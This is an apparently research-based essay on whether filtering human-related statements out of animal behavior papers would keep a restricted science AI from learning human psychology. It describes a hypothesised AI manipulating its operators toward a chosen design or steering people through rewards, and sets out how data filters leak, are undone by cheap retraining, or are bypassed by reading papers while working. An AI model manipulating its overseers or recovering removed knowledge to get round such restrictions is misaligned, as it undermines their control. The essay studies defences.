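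Other terms vary in how much they reveal about people. Christine Harris and Caroline Prouvost reported in 2014 that dogs pushed at their owners more when the owners petted a realistic toy dog than when they read a book aloud. Calling this "jealousy" connects it to human rivalry over love and attention in a way that simply describing the pushing would not. "Personality" usually reveals much less, because behavioral ecologists use it for any consistent difference between individuals, such as when a bird that explores a new room quickly does so again weeks later.

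A plainer word can also change what a result seems to show. Varnon and Moore, in *Reconsidering the Subject and Object of Comparative Cognition*, discuss a 2011 experiment in which bees learned that one mixture of two odors came with sugar and another with something unpleasant. The researchers then shook some of the bees, and these responded less than the others to the unpleasant mixture and to new mixtures between the two. The researchers called this a pessimistic bias. Varnon and Moore prefer to say that shaking improved the bees' ability to tell the odors apart. Their description avoids comparing the bees to anxious people, but it isn't neutral either, because responding less to an in-between odor isn't clearly more accurate.

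How much a loaded word reveals also depends on the reader. People know what jealousy is from their own lives, but a restricted science AI would have to learn the meaning from its training data. If it saw "jealousy" only in descriptions of dogs and toy dogs, the word would mean little more to it than pushing. It would learn the human meaning from sentences that also mention spouses or siblings, so deleting explicit statements about people would also make the remaining loaded words less informative.

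### What researchers have counted

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often animal behavior papers say their findings are relevant to people. The closest counts cover the words in titles, the choice of species, and press releases.

In *The Search for Cognitive Terminology*, Whissell, Abramson and Barber (2013) analyzed 8,572 titles published between 1940 and 2010 in three comparative psychology journals. They counted words for mental processes, such as "memory", "emotion" and "personality", and words built on "behav". Mental words made up about 1% of all title words, or roughly one for every seven titles. In the *Journal of Comparative Psychology*, the only one of the three that covered the whole period, mental words gained on the "behav" words from the 1980s and overtook them in the 1990s. This trend shows that researchers became more willing to discuss animal minds, but not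 that they wrote more about human ones, since a title about memory in jays needn't contain anything about people.

Frank Beach made the classic count of the species studied in animal behavior research in 1950. According to Macrì and Richter, he reviewed one leading journal's articles from 1911 to 1948 and found that the number of species had roughly halved while the number of articles grew. By the end, about 70% of the articles were about the Norway rat. Around 80% dealt with learning, reflexes or the senses, and very few with social or emotional behavior.

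Later counts differ by journal. Fernandez and Lattal report that pigeons, rats, people and other primates account for about 94% of the species used in the *Journal of the Experimental Analysis of Behavior*. *Ethics and Care* found a broader mix in *Animal Behaviour*, with 32% of recent papers on mammals, 21% on birds and 21% on insects. *Taxonomic Bias Persists in Ecology and Evolution Research Despite Decades of Concern* (Pollo and Kasumovic, 2026) used software to sort 1.38 million papers by animal group and found that the share of papers on mammals in behavior journals has grown since 2001.

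More research on mammals probably means more findings that also hold for people. But it is poor evidence of what researchers were trying to learn, because they also choose species for practical reasons. Pigeons, for instance, are hardy, can live for 20 years, and fit commercially available equipment.

Counts from press releases come closest to measuring how often research is said to be relevant to people, although they cover health research. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, compared 117 British university press releases about nonhuman research with the papers behind them. In 21% of cases, the press release referred to people, explicitly or implicitly, and the paper didn't. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science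 news*, had found this in 36% of press releases from 2011. In the 2019 study, 72% of news stories added a reference to people when the press release had done so, compared with 9% when it hadn't.

Press officers and journalists therefore add claims about people that the researchers left out, and a developer might reasonably include a paper but exclude the news about it. These percentages don't show how many papers contain such claims. Researchers could find out by using the same coding scheme to class each sentence in a sample of behavior papers as about humans, implicitly about humans or not about humans.

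### Why researchers mention people

Public health agencies have to justify their spending by its benefits to human health, so they ask applicants to do the same. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), for example, requires a short statement of each project's relevance to public health. Macrì and Richter complain that researchers almost have to call their work "translational", meaning that it should lead to treatments for patients, to get funded. Varnon and Moore suggest that researchers could improve their chances of funding by studying animals that affect people, such as venomous snakes. Applicants who have explained a project's human relevance to a funder can easily reuse that explanation in the eventual paper.

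This pressure probably grew in 2025. In April, the NIH announced it would expand research based on human cells, computer models and patient data, and reduce its use of animals. In July, it said it would stop issuing calls for proposals exclusively for animal models. Scientists can still apply to study rats, but they may now compete with others who study human tissue directly, which gives them more reason to explain what rats can show about people.

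By 2026, biomedical researchers were still divided over how well animal results predict human ones. *The 5% Problem*, a review published that July, examines their responses to a 2024 analysis that found that only about 5% of treatments that succeed in animals are later approved for human use. Some researchers defend animal models in particular areas, others consider the whole approach exhausted, and many mention the figure in passing and continue with animal experiments. The low approval rate is also a reason to distrust hopeful statements about future treatments, even where a statement about how people already behave is sound.

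An ecologist who watches wild birds and never applies to a health agency for funding must have less incentive to claim that the work is relevant to people. Statements of human relevance should therefore be more common in papers about laboratory rats than in papers about finches. Researchers could easily test this prediction by counting such statements.

### What deletion leaves behind

Even without its statements about people, the invented abstract describes a strange experiment. The risky lever gives an average of 1.6 pellets per press, less than the safe lever's two. The experiment uses this design because casinos offer people the same kind of bet.

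Comparative psychologists have worked this way for more than a century. *Why the study of comparative psychology is important to neuroscientists* recommends early methods that they designed to study human phenomena in animals. In one, from Walter Hunter, the subject has to wait before responding to get a reward, and researchers have used it to compare children with rats, dogs and raccoons. A paper about raccoons that left out any mention of children would still describe a task that a psychologist thought worth giving to a child.

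The choice of question can be more informative than the answer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are 100 conceivable biases and people have 30 of them. Researchers test rats for 20 of those 30, but for only 7 of the other 70. People therefore have 20 of the 27 tested biases, or 74%. Learning that a bias was tested in rats raises the probability that people have it from 0.30 to 0.74, a larger increase than a positive result gave when the choice of question carried no information. With the same likelihoods for rats as before, a negative result would lower the probability from 0.74 to 0.55, still well above 0.30.

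Researchers disagree about how strongly an interest in people shapes the field. Mercado recalls that in 1993 Sara Shettleworth urged colleagues to stop studying "other species doing things that people do" and turn to problems that matter in nature. Mercado thinks the field's dominant goal today is to understand how animal minds evolved. But *Bottoms-up! Rejecting Top-down Human-centered Approaches in Comparative Psychology* argues that too much research still begins and ends with humans. A review of 40 years of research, summarized in the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History's *More Than One Cognition*, reached a similar conclusion. *Collaborating with Behavior Analysts Could Avert a Crisis in Comparative Psychology* (Kyonka, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2015) says that researchers in behavior analysis, the branch of psychology that grew out of Skinner's work, often relate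 animal research to human behavior. The choice of question would therefore reveal more about researchers' interest in people in a study of lever pressing than in one of how jays hide food.

The choice of question also reveals less than an explicit statement would. It can suggest that people have some version of a bias, but not how strong the bias is or where it shows up in their lives. A system could make this inference only if it knew how researchers pick their topics, which it could learn from a single sentence left in its training data, such as Macrì and Richter's complaint about what scientists have to do to get funded.

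## What a language model could work out about people from animal research

Researchers test rats for biases that people have, so anyone who knows this can learn about people from the choice of experiments. Doing so requires combining facts from many papers, none of which states the conclusion. Language models can do some of this during training, even without being asked.

### Facts that no document states

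Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, call this ability inductive out-of-context reasoning. A model trains on many documents that each contain a little indirect evidence of a hidden fact. It later has to state or use the fact without seeing the documents again or writing out any reasoning. The researchers wanted to know whether censoring training data works, because a model might still infer a dangerous fact from hints after developers deleted every sentence that stated it.

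In their clearest experiment, the researchers gave five large cities meaningless names, so that Paris became "City 50337". They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, on about 5,000 statements per city, each giving the city's distance or direction from a known city at least 2,000 kilometers away. (Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on narrower data.) The distance from Sydney places the hidden city on a circle, the distance from a second city usually leaves two possible points, and a third distance usually leaves one. When asked which city a name stood for, the models answered correctly 56% of the time on average. The models also assigned a 57% probability to the right local food when the alternatives came from neighboring countries.

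The other four tasks had mixed results:

| Hidden fact | What each training document contained | Result with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time | Individual flips | The models' answers gave away the right coin in 22 of 24 cases |
| A rule of arithmetic, such as "add 14" | An input and its output | Models could define most simple rules but struggled with more complex ones |
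| Which two of five rules produced the data | Inputs and outputs, without a name for the rule | Poor, though better than guessing |
| Whether each of several variables is 0 or 1 | Whether a sum of some variables is odd or even | Models gave the right value an average probability of 80% |

The coin task requires combining a lot of evidence, since telling the two coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models did worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the documents in the prompt instead of training on them, so the models had probably learned the hidden facts during training. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave to both.

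Treutlein and colleagues doubted that the models of 2024 could do this in cases that matter for safety, because real evidence is messier and mixed with irrelevant text. Their doubt offers little reassurance now, because the models of 2026 are far more capable and often reason at length before answering, which the experiment didn't allow. Much of scientists' work is also combining scattered evidence, so developers could hardly remove this ability from a science AI without making it worse at its job.

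Later experiments help show when models make such connections. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), GPT-4o read descriptions of invented chatbots and could then name at least one of them from examples of its replies. A science AI might similarly recognize, in a record of its users' choices, a pattern it had read about in rats. In *Lessons from studying two hop latent reasoning*, models couldn't combine two invented facts learned from separate documents without writing out their reasoning. They could when both facts appeared in the same document, or when they already knew one of them from their original training. A restricted science AI would know a lot about rats from its original training, so it might need only one stray fact about people to connect the two.

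A language model trained only on texts about animals could estimate human behavior from that of related species, much as someone could locate a city from its distances to other cities. It could learn from biology texts that humans are primates, and roughly how long ago their line separated from those of chimpanzees, capuchins and rats. But relatedness is a much poorer guide to behavior than distance is to location. Chimpanzees and bonobos, for example, are closely related but behave differently.

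The models in the city experiment had also been trained on a lot of text about Paris before the experiment began. Once they had connected "City 50337" with Paris, they could use everything they had learned about France. A system that worked out from animal papers that people probably dislike losses would have no such knowledge about mortgages, elections or marriages.

### What any paper reveals about its authors

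Excluding research on animal behavior might seem pointless, since people also wrote the rest of the training text. Mathematics textbooks contain problems about shoppers and train passengers. Medical researchers hide which patients received the placebo because people's expectations affect how they feel, or at least what they report. Chemists disclose conflicts of interest because money can bias a researcher's judgment. To predict the next sentence of any paper, a model also has to learn something about how researchers argue, when they hedge and what objections they expect from reviewers.

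This objection is correct that a system trained on ordinary scientific prose will acquire some implicit model of people. But that applies to chemistry papers as much as to animal behavior papers, so it isn't a reason to treat behavior papers as either safe or dangerous. Developers need to know how much a system could learn about people from behavior papers that it couldn't already learn from the rest of its training text. The models trained on measurements of stars and fluids avoid most of this problem, but they can't read scientific papers.

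### What direct data on people provides

Models that learn directly from human choices are a useful comparison. The best known is Centaur, whose simulated players behaved oddly in the game where the better option switched halfway through. Marcel Binz and colleagues built it in 2024 by fine-tuning Meta's language model Llama 3.1 on Psych-101, a collection of 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments.

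In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Nick Oh and Fernand Gobet measure how much a model reduces uncertainty about what a person will choose. The score is

(ln k − L) / ln k,

where k is the number of options and L is the average of −ln p. Here p is the probability the model gave to the option the person actually chose. Guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. Across 34 experiments, Centaur scored 0.47, while the classic cognitive models that psychologists had written for particular tasks scored 0.30. If every choice were between two options, Centaur's score would mean that it typically gave about 69% to the option the person chose, and the classic models' score would mean about 62%. General language models that hadn't trained on Psych-101 scored between 0.32 and 0.34.

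Centaur has 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Oh and Gobet trained a model with 0.6 billion on the same data in about four hours on a single chip, and it scored 0.46. They also trained a model with 14 billion parameters on fractions of the data. Their figures imply that about two-thirds of its improvement came from the first sixteenth of Psych-101, or roughly 670,000 choices. A fairly small leak of human data could therefore give a system a lot of information about people that it would otherwise lack.

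Some classic models use learning rules like Rescorla and Wagner's, fitted to human choices. A system that learned the rules only from animal research would probably score even lower, so for tasks like these, the animal literature is probably a poor substitute for direct data.

What a language model learns from people in one task often doesn't help it predict people in another, and there's little reason to expect data from rats to help more. On 18 experiments that weren't in Psych-101, only 3 of the 14 models that Oh and Gobet fine-tuned beat the best general model without that training. However, larger models did better on the new experiments, with no sign that the benefit was leveling off. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) also describes Centaur as outperforming its base model on tasks that weren't in its training data.

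Critics have suggested that Centaur mostly continues the pattern of a person's earlier choices without using the details of the task. Oh and Gobet tested this on their own models by replacing what people saw and won with vague phrases such as "some points". The models' predictions fell below chance on average, which is good evidence that the models use those details. Part of the drop may have occurred because the vague records were unfamiliar to the models, which had trained only on complete ones. A science AI that logged its users' choices would also have the details, because the users would be responding to its own answers.

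### What changes minds in conversation

Predicting which key someone will press is very different from talking them into something. The evidence on conversation is mostly about persuasion. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion from manipulation because persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject. The two overlap in practice, because a persuader can offer false reasons.

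*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI models and human experts could change people's views on British policy issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a typed conversation. The AI moved them 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, including four world champions who had helped choose the issues and had been paid to prepare. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and members of the public by 8.2.

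Most of this advantage seems to come from the amount of information the AI provides. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while the AI produced nearly 300 words in under a second. The researchers then slowed the AI down and limited its messages to human length. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were.

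Thirteen groups is a small sample, and the limits changed the AI's speed and the length of its responses as well as the number of claims it made. But *Just the Facts* (2026) found something similar in conversations about conspiracy theories. An AI that only provided relevant facts and counterarguments, without being told to persuade, reduced belief about as much as one that was trying to persuade. The effect was much smaller only when the researchers told the AI not to use evidence or reasoned counterarguments.

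Claims don't have to be true to persuade people. In the policy conversations, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of view, and people could barely tell when a partner was making things up. Flooding people with false claims they can't check is manipulation, and it takes little insight into their psychology.

Knowledge of the listener has mattered much less in these studies. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people. Personalizing the arguments, for example to a person's age, politics or stated views on the issue, added only 0.43 points on average. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Some psychological strategies did worse than the basic instruction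 to be persuasive, including moral reframing, which presents an argument in terms of the listener's values. Argyle and colleagues (2025) also found no evidence that tailoring messages to individuals was much more effective than using a single generic message.

Changing what people do may require different methods from changing what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behavior, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier evidence that conversations packed with information are less effective at prompting political action. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus to charity, the AI raised donations by 21 pence over a neutral conversation, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. The AI did this by explaining what a donation would achieve, so facts were useful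 there too. About four and a half months later, there was no detectable effect on a new donation decision. The change in policy views had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

Covert persuasion has been much weaker. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots, one of which quietly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, that chatbot had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, whereas one openly persuasive conversation moved opinion by 21. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues more broadly that the large effects in studies haven't appeared in the real world.

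These results are only partly reassuring about a science AI. The covert chatbot had to wait for its user to bring up one economic policy. A science AI with the goal of getting its operators to build a particular design would discuss that design with them all the time, and they would expect it to argue for its recommendations.

### What animal research could contribute

A science AI arguing for a reactor design would need facts about reactors, which it would have anyway. It could also learn to argue fluently from any large collection of papers, since scientific papers are written to convince skeptical readers with evidence. Knowledge of the subject and fluent argument appear to matter most in conversation, and removing the research on animal behavior would do little to reduce either.

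Animal research describes how animals respond to rewards, delays and allies, so it could mainly help a persuader understand its listener. Understanding the listener seems to be the least valuable ingredient of persuasion, but the persuasion experiments can't settle this. Personalization added facts about one listener to models that had already learned about people from an enormous amount of human writing. Nobody has measured how persuasive a model would be without that general knowledge. Such a model might make blunders that no number of facts could make up for, such as insulting the person it was trying to convince.

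Animal research is probably more useful to an AI that controls rewards. In the two-option reward game, the adversary that used only Q-learning did much worse than the one trained on human choices, but it still had some success against the network that imitated people. Developers may therefore have more reason to worry about behavior papers if their AI will decide when people receive rewards than if it will only answer questions.

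### A direct test

Nobody appears to have published a study that trains a model only on animal research and then tests it on human psychology. The closest work either covers only animals or uses models already trained on text about people. *MICE* (2026) describes a model of mouse behavior that was trained on five datasets and tested on a sixth. It came within 3.3 points of a model trained on the sixth dataset alone, but all six were about mice. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn Hidden Markov Models In-context* (2025) reports tests of general language models on sequences of choices by mice and rats. On the rat data, their predictions were much worse than a specialized model's. Even good predictions wouldn't have shown what the models learned from animals, because general models have read so much about people.

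Researchers could run a direct test by training several models from scratch on the same base of mathematics, physics, chemistry and nonbehavioral biology. The models would differ only in what the researchers added:

| Model | Text added to the shared base |
|---|---|
| Biology only | More nonbehavioral biology |
| Animal behavior | Animal behavior papers as published |
| Edited animal behavior | The same papers without statements about people or data on them, plus enough biology to make up the length |
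| Human psychology | Human psychology papers |

All four additions should be the same length, so that no model has an advantage from training on more text. The biology-only model would show how much a system learns about people from ordinary scientific prose. If the animal behavior model did better, the difference would measure what the behavior papers add. If the edited papers gave nearly the same advantage, most of the useful knowledge would be in the animal results themselves. The human psychology model would show how much a model could learn about people from text of that length.

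The researchers would then ask each model to predict human choices in experiments like those in Psych-101. They would have to rewrite the tasks in simple symbols. Otherwise, a model that had never read about money or slot machines might fail only because it didn't understand the instructions. *BehaviorBench* (2026) tests a wider range of abilities, including strategic decisions and inferring people's traits, and could be useful later.

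Researchers should repeat the prediction test after fine-tuning each model on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 human choices. An AI in use would soon see some human behavior, and papers about animals might help it learn from that behavior faster. Suppose the animal behavior model needed 1,000 human choices to reach an accuracy that the biology-only model reached with 3,000. The papers would have saved about 2,000 human choices. Developers could compare that number with how much data their system would collect from its users.

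To test influence, the researchers would have each model write a program that places the rewards in the two-option game. The programs could first play against the network that imitates people, and the two earlier adversaries could play against it for comparison. Each model's best programs would then play against volunteers, who would learn the purpose afterward.

The human part of the test would need a fairly large sample. Suppose the animal behavior model steered people to the target 60% of the time and the biology-only model 57%, and that individual scores had a standard deviation of 15 points. A study would need about 390 people per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. The standard deviation is a guess, so the researchers would need a pilot study to estimate it before setting the sample size.

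Model size is a harder problem. Researchers could afford to train many small models from scratch, but small models may be unable to make the inferences that worry developers. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at piecing together hidden facts, and larger models were better at predicting people's behavior in unfamiliar experiments. So even if small models learned nothing about people from the animal papers, a large one might. The researchers would need to train each version at several sizes, let the models write out their reasoning, and see whether the advantage from the animal papers grows with size.

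## Filtering statements about people out of scientific text

A science AI would train on far more papers than anyone could edit by hand, so its developers would need software to find the statements about people in animal research. No published filter seems to do this for psychology. The closest tested parallel is *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, in which Neil Rathi and Alec Radford removed medical content from language models' training text while trying to keep biology.

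The researchers used medicine as a stand-in for more dangerous subjects, which the models they could afford to train were too small to learn. Medicine is also a useful stand-in for human psychology, because it overlaps with biology much as human psychology overlaps with animal behavior.

### Whole documents or single words

Document-level filtering drops a whole document if it seems to contain unwanted material, while token-level filtering removes only the unwanted words or phrases. A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which a language model reads text. Rathi and Radford compared the two methods on a large collection of educational web pages. Their document classifier marked 18% of the pages as medical, but only half the tokens on those pages were medical. Dropping those pages would discard a lot of non-medical text. It would also miss medical text on many other pages, since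 about 77% of all pages had at least one medical token.

A model can learn a surprising amount from scattered phrases. The early language model GPT-2 was trained on English pages but picked up some basic French from the occasional French phrases in them.

A token filter has to learn from examples of medical and nonmedical tokens, and labeling millions of tokens by hand would take too long. Rathi and Radford got their labels from a sparse autoencoder, a tool for interpreting language models. A language model represents each token it reads as a long list of numbers that mean little to a person. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite this list as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Each feature tends to respond to a recognizable kind of text, such as references to health. The labeling went as follows:

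1. Rathi and Radford took an existing sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features, built for Google's Gemma 2 model. One language model described each feature in words, and another picked out the medical ones. After discarding unreliable descriptions, they had 600 medical features.
2. They labeled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. One feature wasn't enough, because ordinary biochemistry could activate a general health feature.
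3. They extended the label to neighboring tokens that activated any medical feature at all, and repeated this until nothing changed. This way they could catch all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word.
4. They trained a much cheaper classifier to imitate the labels, and ran it on the whole collection.

The classifier reads the text on both sides of a token, because "virus" can belong to medicine or to computing. Rathi and Radford scored it with a measure called F1:

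F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Precision, P, is the share of marked tokens that are medical, and recall, R, is the share of medical tokens that the classifier marks. The final classifier scored 0.894 on web pages, where 1 would be perfect agreement with the labels, some of which were wrong.

A language model learns by predicting the next token, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts. Rathi and Radford tried two ways of using the classifier's marks. In loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also skips this training, and it replaces each medical token with a meaningless placeholder. Masking keeps the sentences readable, but the model can use the medical words as context and may learn something about them that way. Removal would therefore be safer for a restricted science AI.

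### What the filtered models lost

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and both token removal and document filtering worked better on larger models. The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

These factors correspond to much smaller differences in prediction loss, because loss falls slowly as computation grows. For example, if loss were proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of computation, cutting C by a factor of 7,000 would raise the loss by 56%, and cutting it by a factor of 30 would raise it by 19%.

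On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored near chance. When asked how adults usually get botulism, a model trained with loss masking named bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. The token-filtered models did slightly worse on biology questions but about as well as before on other subjects.

*DETER*, by Maria Ios Glarou and Martin Jaggi, repeated both kinds of filtering on models with up to about a billion parameters and found a larger decline in biology. They measured how much probability a model gave to the right answer, which can reveal a decline before the model starts choosing wrong answers. Loss on biology questions rose about a third as much as loss on medical questions, and it rose much less on other subjects. In a filter for human psychology, the neighboring subject would be animal behavior, so filtering would probably weaken the model's knowledge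 of the papers that developers most wanted to keep.

Filtering also works on other subjects. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) removed virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialized programming language from training data. As models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the filtered ones fell further behind unfiltered ones on the removed subjects but stayed close on the rest.

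In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered the training documents of models with 6.9 billion parameters to keep out biology that could help someone build a weapon. A language model extracted a list of 6,178 technical terms from about 15,000 papers on the unwanted topics. The stronger version of the filter dropped any document that contained at least two of these terms, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A weaker version used a classifier to recheck some suspicious documents in the final stage.

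The list caught 98% of the unwanted documents in tests, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were unwanted, depending on the test set. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little. In the test where the models judged each possible answer separately, accuracy on the unwanted topics fell from 36% to 24%, about what guessing would give. The average score on general tests fell by only half a point.

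### Putting the knowledge back

Further training can undo a filter. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models on medical articles until those models predicted such articles as well as the unfiltered ones did. They did the same with a model that had learned medicine and then gone through RMU, a method for making a trained model forget a subject. For the largest models, undoing token removal took 13 times as much text as undoing RMU, while undoing document filtering took one and a half times as much.

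In *DETER*, a model with a billion parameters needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical articles (roughly 75,000 words, or perhaps a dozen journal articles) to recover from document filtering, and about 230,000 to recover from token filtering. Glarou and Jaggi raised the amount needed to 2.1 million tokens by periodically training the model to get worse at predicting some of the documents they had filtered out. Their measure may make recovery look easier than it is, because a model trained on few medical articles can improve quickly just by learning how they are written.

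The models of O'Brien and colleagues resisted retraining for much longer, through as many as 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens about the unwanted topics. These models were larger, and the researchers tested how well they answered questions rather than how well they predicted text, so the two results aren't directly comparable. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) disputes that missing knowledge is why these models were slow to retrain.

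Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that even that much retraining would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable text. In their own experiment, on models that learn from protein sequences, they spent about $80 to restore what the largest model had lost through filtering.

O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker may find it harder to get good text than to pay for the computation. The collection they used for retraining was part of a project that cost over $200,000. But the difficulty of finding text would hardly stop someone from teaching a science AI about people, since anyone can get novels, advice columns and psychology textbooks. The AI might also learn about people without an attacker. If its developers kept training it on scientists' ratings of its answers, they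 would be teaching it about scientists.

A model can also use knowledge that it reads while working. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions on the unwanted topics, each based on a paper's abstract. Their filtered models answered well when given the abstract. The researchers prevented this with a treatment after training that disrupts how a model processes text on those topics, but the treatment failed when they also retrained the model. A science AI that could search the literature might find a psychology paper and apply it, even if its developers had carefully filtered the training text.

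### Filtering a behavior paper

Developers could build a filter for behavior papers in much the same way. They would look for features that respond to passages about people, use them to label a sample of papers, and train a classifier on the result. If no suitable features existed, a language model could label whole sentences instead. Rathi and Radford found that token classifiers trained on sentence or document labels made only slightly worse filters. Sentence labels would suit this task because a human-relevance statement is usually at least a clause long.

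The filter would handle some passages better than others:

| Passage in an animal paper | Likely result |
|---|---|
| A suggestion that pauses could help gamblers stop | Caught, because it names a kind of person |
| A column of dog owners' ages | Caught, if the filter reads column headings |
| A remark that the result may hold for "our own species" | Easy for a keyword list to miss, though a good classifier should catch it |
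| A note that two human observers scored the videos | Perhaps deleted by mistake, although it reveals almost nothing about human minds |
| The Rescorla-Wagner rule, fitted to rats | Missed |
| A task in which the risky lever pays less on average than the safe one | Missed |

Even a perfect classifier would miss the last two passages because both are about rats, even though the learning rule also holds for people and the choice of task reflects an interest in gambling. Rathi and Radford point out a similar gap in their own method. Their classifier detects text that contains medical knowledge, but they want to remove text that makes a model better at medicine. They suggest that future filters could estimate how much each passage influences a model's abilities. Such a filter might find the rat experiments that improve predictions about people, but developers would need human data to build it.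 It would also remove sound animal research because that research helps a model predict human behavior.

The protein experiment by Maiwald and colleagues gives some idea of how much a model can learn from related material. They removed all viral proteins from the training data and tested how well models predicted the effects of mutations in those proteins. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the ones trained without viral proteins still improved about a third as much as the ones trained on unfiltered data. That fraction doesn't carry over to behavior, but the result shows that a model can get better at a removed subject by learning more from related material. Their strictest filter also removed nonviral proteins that closely resembled viral ones. The equivalent for psychology would be to remove the rat experiments too.

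Replacing words with a placeholder shows the model that something was removed. If a placeholder replaces "humans" in a sentence about a habit they share with rats, the model can still learn that some unnamed animal has the habit, and it might work out which animal from other sentences. Rathi and Radford's filtered models could still tell medical tokens from others nearly as well as the unfiltered ones could, so a model can recognize a missing subject even when it has learned little about it.

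When Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions, those with token removal declined them about twice as often as the unfiltered model and rarely declined ordinary requests. Developers might train a science AI to decline questions about people in the same way. But token-filtered models were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another, so it might be hard to train the AI to answer questions about human eyesight and decline those about human trust.

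### An example with errors

Suppose a collection has 1,000 behavior papers of 6,000 words each, or 6 million words in all. Of these papers, 400 don't mention people. Another 500 contain statements about human relevance, which take up 3% of their text, or 180 words per paper. The other 100 report data on people as well as animals, and half their text is about people. The collection would then contain 390,000 words about people.

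Suppose also that a real sentence filter would find 90% of this text, and that 75% of what it deleted would be about people. The choices compare as follows:

| Filter (all numbers invented) | Words removed | Words about animals lost | Words about people left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop every paper that mentions people | 3,600,000 | 3,210,000 | 0 |
| Drop only the papers with data on people | 600,000 | 300,000 | 90,000 |
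| Delete only sentences about people, without errors | 390,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete only sentences about people, with errors | 468,000 | 117,000 | 39,000 |

Dropping every paper that mentions people removes 60% of the collection, while the sentence filter removes 8%. The sentence filter saves about 3.1 million words of animal research but leaves 39,000 words about people, or about 1,560 sentences at 25 words each.

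These leftovers matter more when many papers repeat the same statement. Suppose the statement that people keep waiting once they have waited a while appears in 20 papers. If the filter has a 90% chance of catching each instance, independently of the others, its chance of catching all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. That leaves an 88% chance that at least one reaches the model. Raising the catch rate to 99% would reduce that chance to 18%. Real errors wouldn't be independent, since a filter that misses a phrasing once will probably miss it every time.

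Rathi and Radford measured the effect of errors by flipping some of their classifier's labels. When errors were rare, even a small increase made filtering much less effective. Developers can compensate by lowering the classifier's threshold for deleting text, which removes more of both subjects. Large models could still learn much of the wanted subject from what remained, but the most aggressive filters made the models worse at everything. Filtering also has to start early, because it became about ten times less effective when Rathi and Radford waited until 40% of the way through training.

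Roland and colleagues' method may handle missed labels better than filtering does. They add small modules to a network, each of which learns mainly from one labeled subject, and later switch off the modules they don't want. When only part of the data was labeled, this removed the unwanted abilities far better than filtering. Developers of a science AI could put human psychology in such a module and delete it before anyone used the system. But the module could only hold what the AI learned from passages about people, and the rest of the network would still learn about human psychology from the rat experiments.

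### Words that animals and people share

Rathi and Radford's filter separated clinical knowledge from everything else, so it didn't have to separate statements about people from the rest of a behavior paper. Their instructions listed both "animal behavior and cognition" and psychology as nonmedical, so the filter was meant to keep both. Clinical writing also has a distinctive vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues' list includes "neutrophil degranulation" and "interferon response", terms that hardly anyone uses outside biology and medicine.

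Papers on rats and papers on people both use words such as "learn", "fear" and "trust". *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could misuse AI safety methods, argues that a keyword filter can remove specific facts fairly easily, but that removing abstract concepts takes a trained model. O'Brien and colleagues kept a term on their blocklist only if at least 40% of its occurrences in the labeled papers were in unwanted papers. If half the uses of "fear" in a collection were in human studies, the word would pass that test and count against every paper on fear in rats.

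The sentence "The subjects came to fear the tone after three shocks" could appear in a paper about rats or in one about people. A classifier might use the rest of the paper to identify the subjects as rats and correctly keep the sentence. A reader could still learn something true about people from it, because fear in rats and fear in people have a great deal in common. Context is more useful for deciding whether "virus" is a medical term, since computer viruses have little in common with biological ones.

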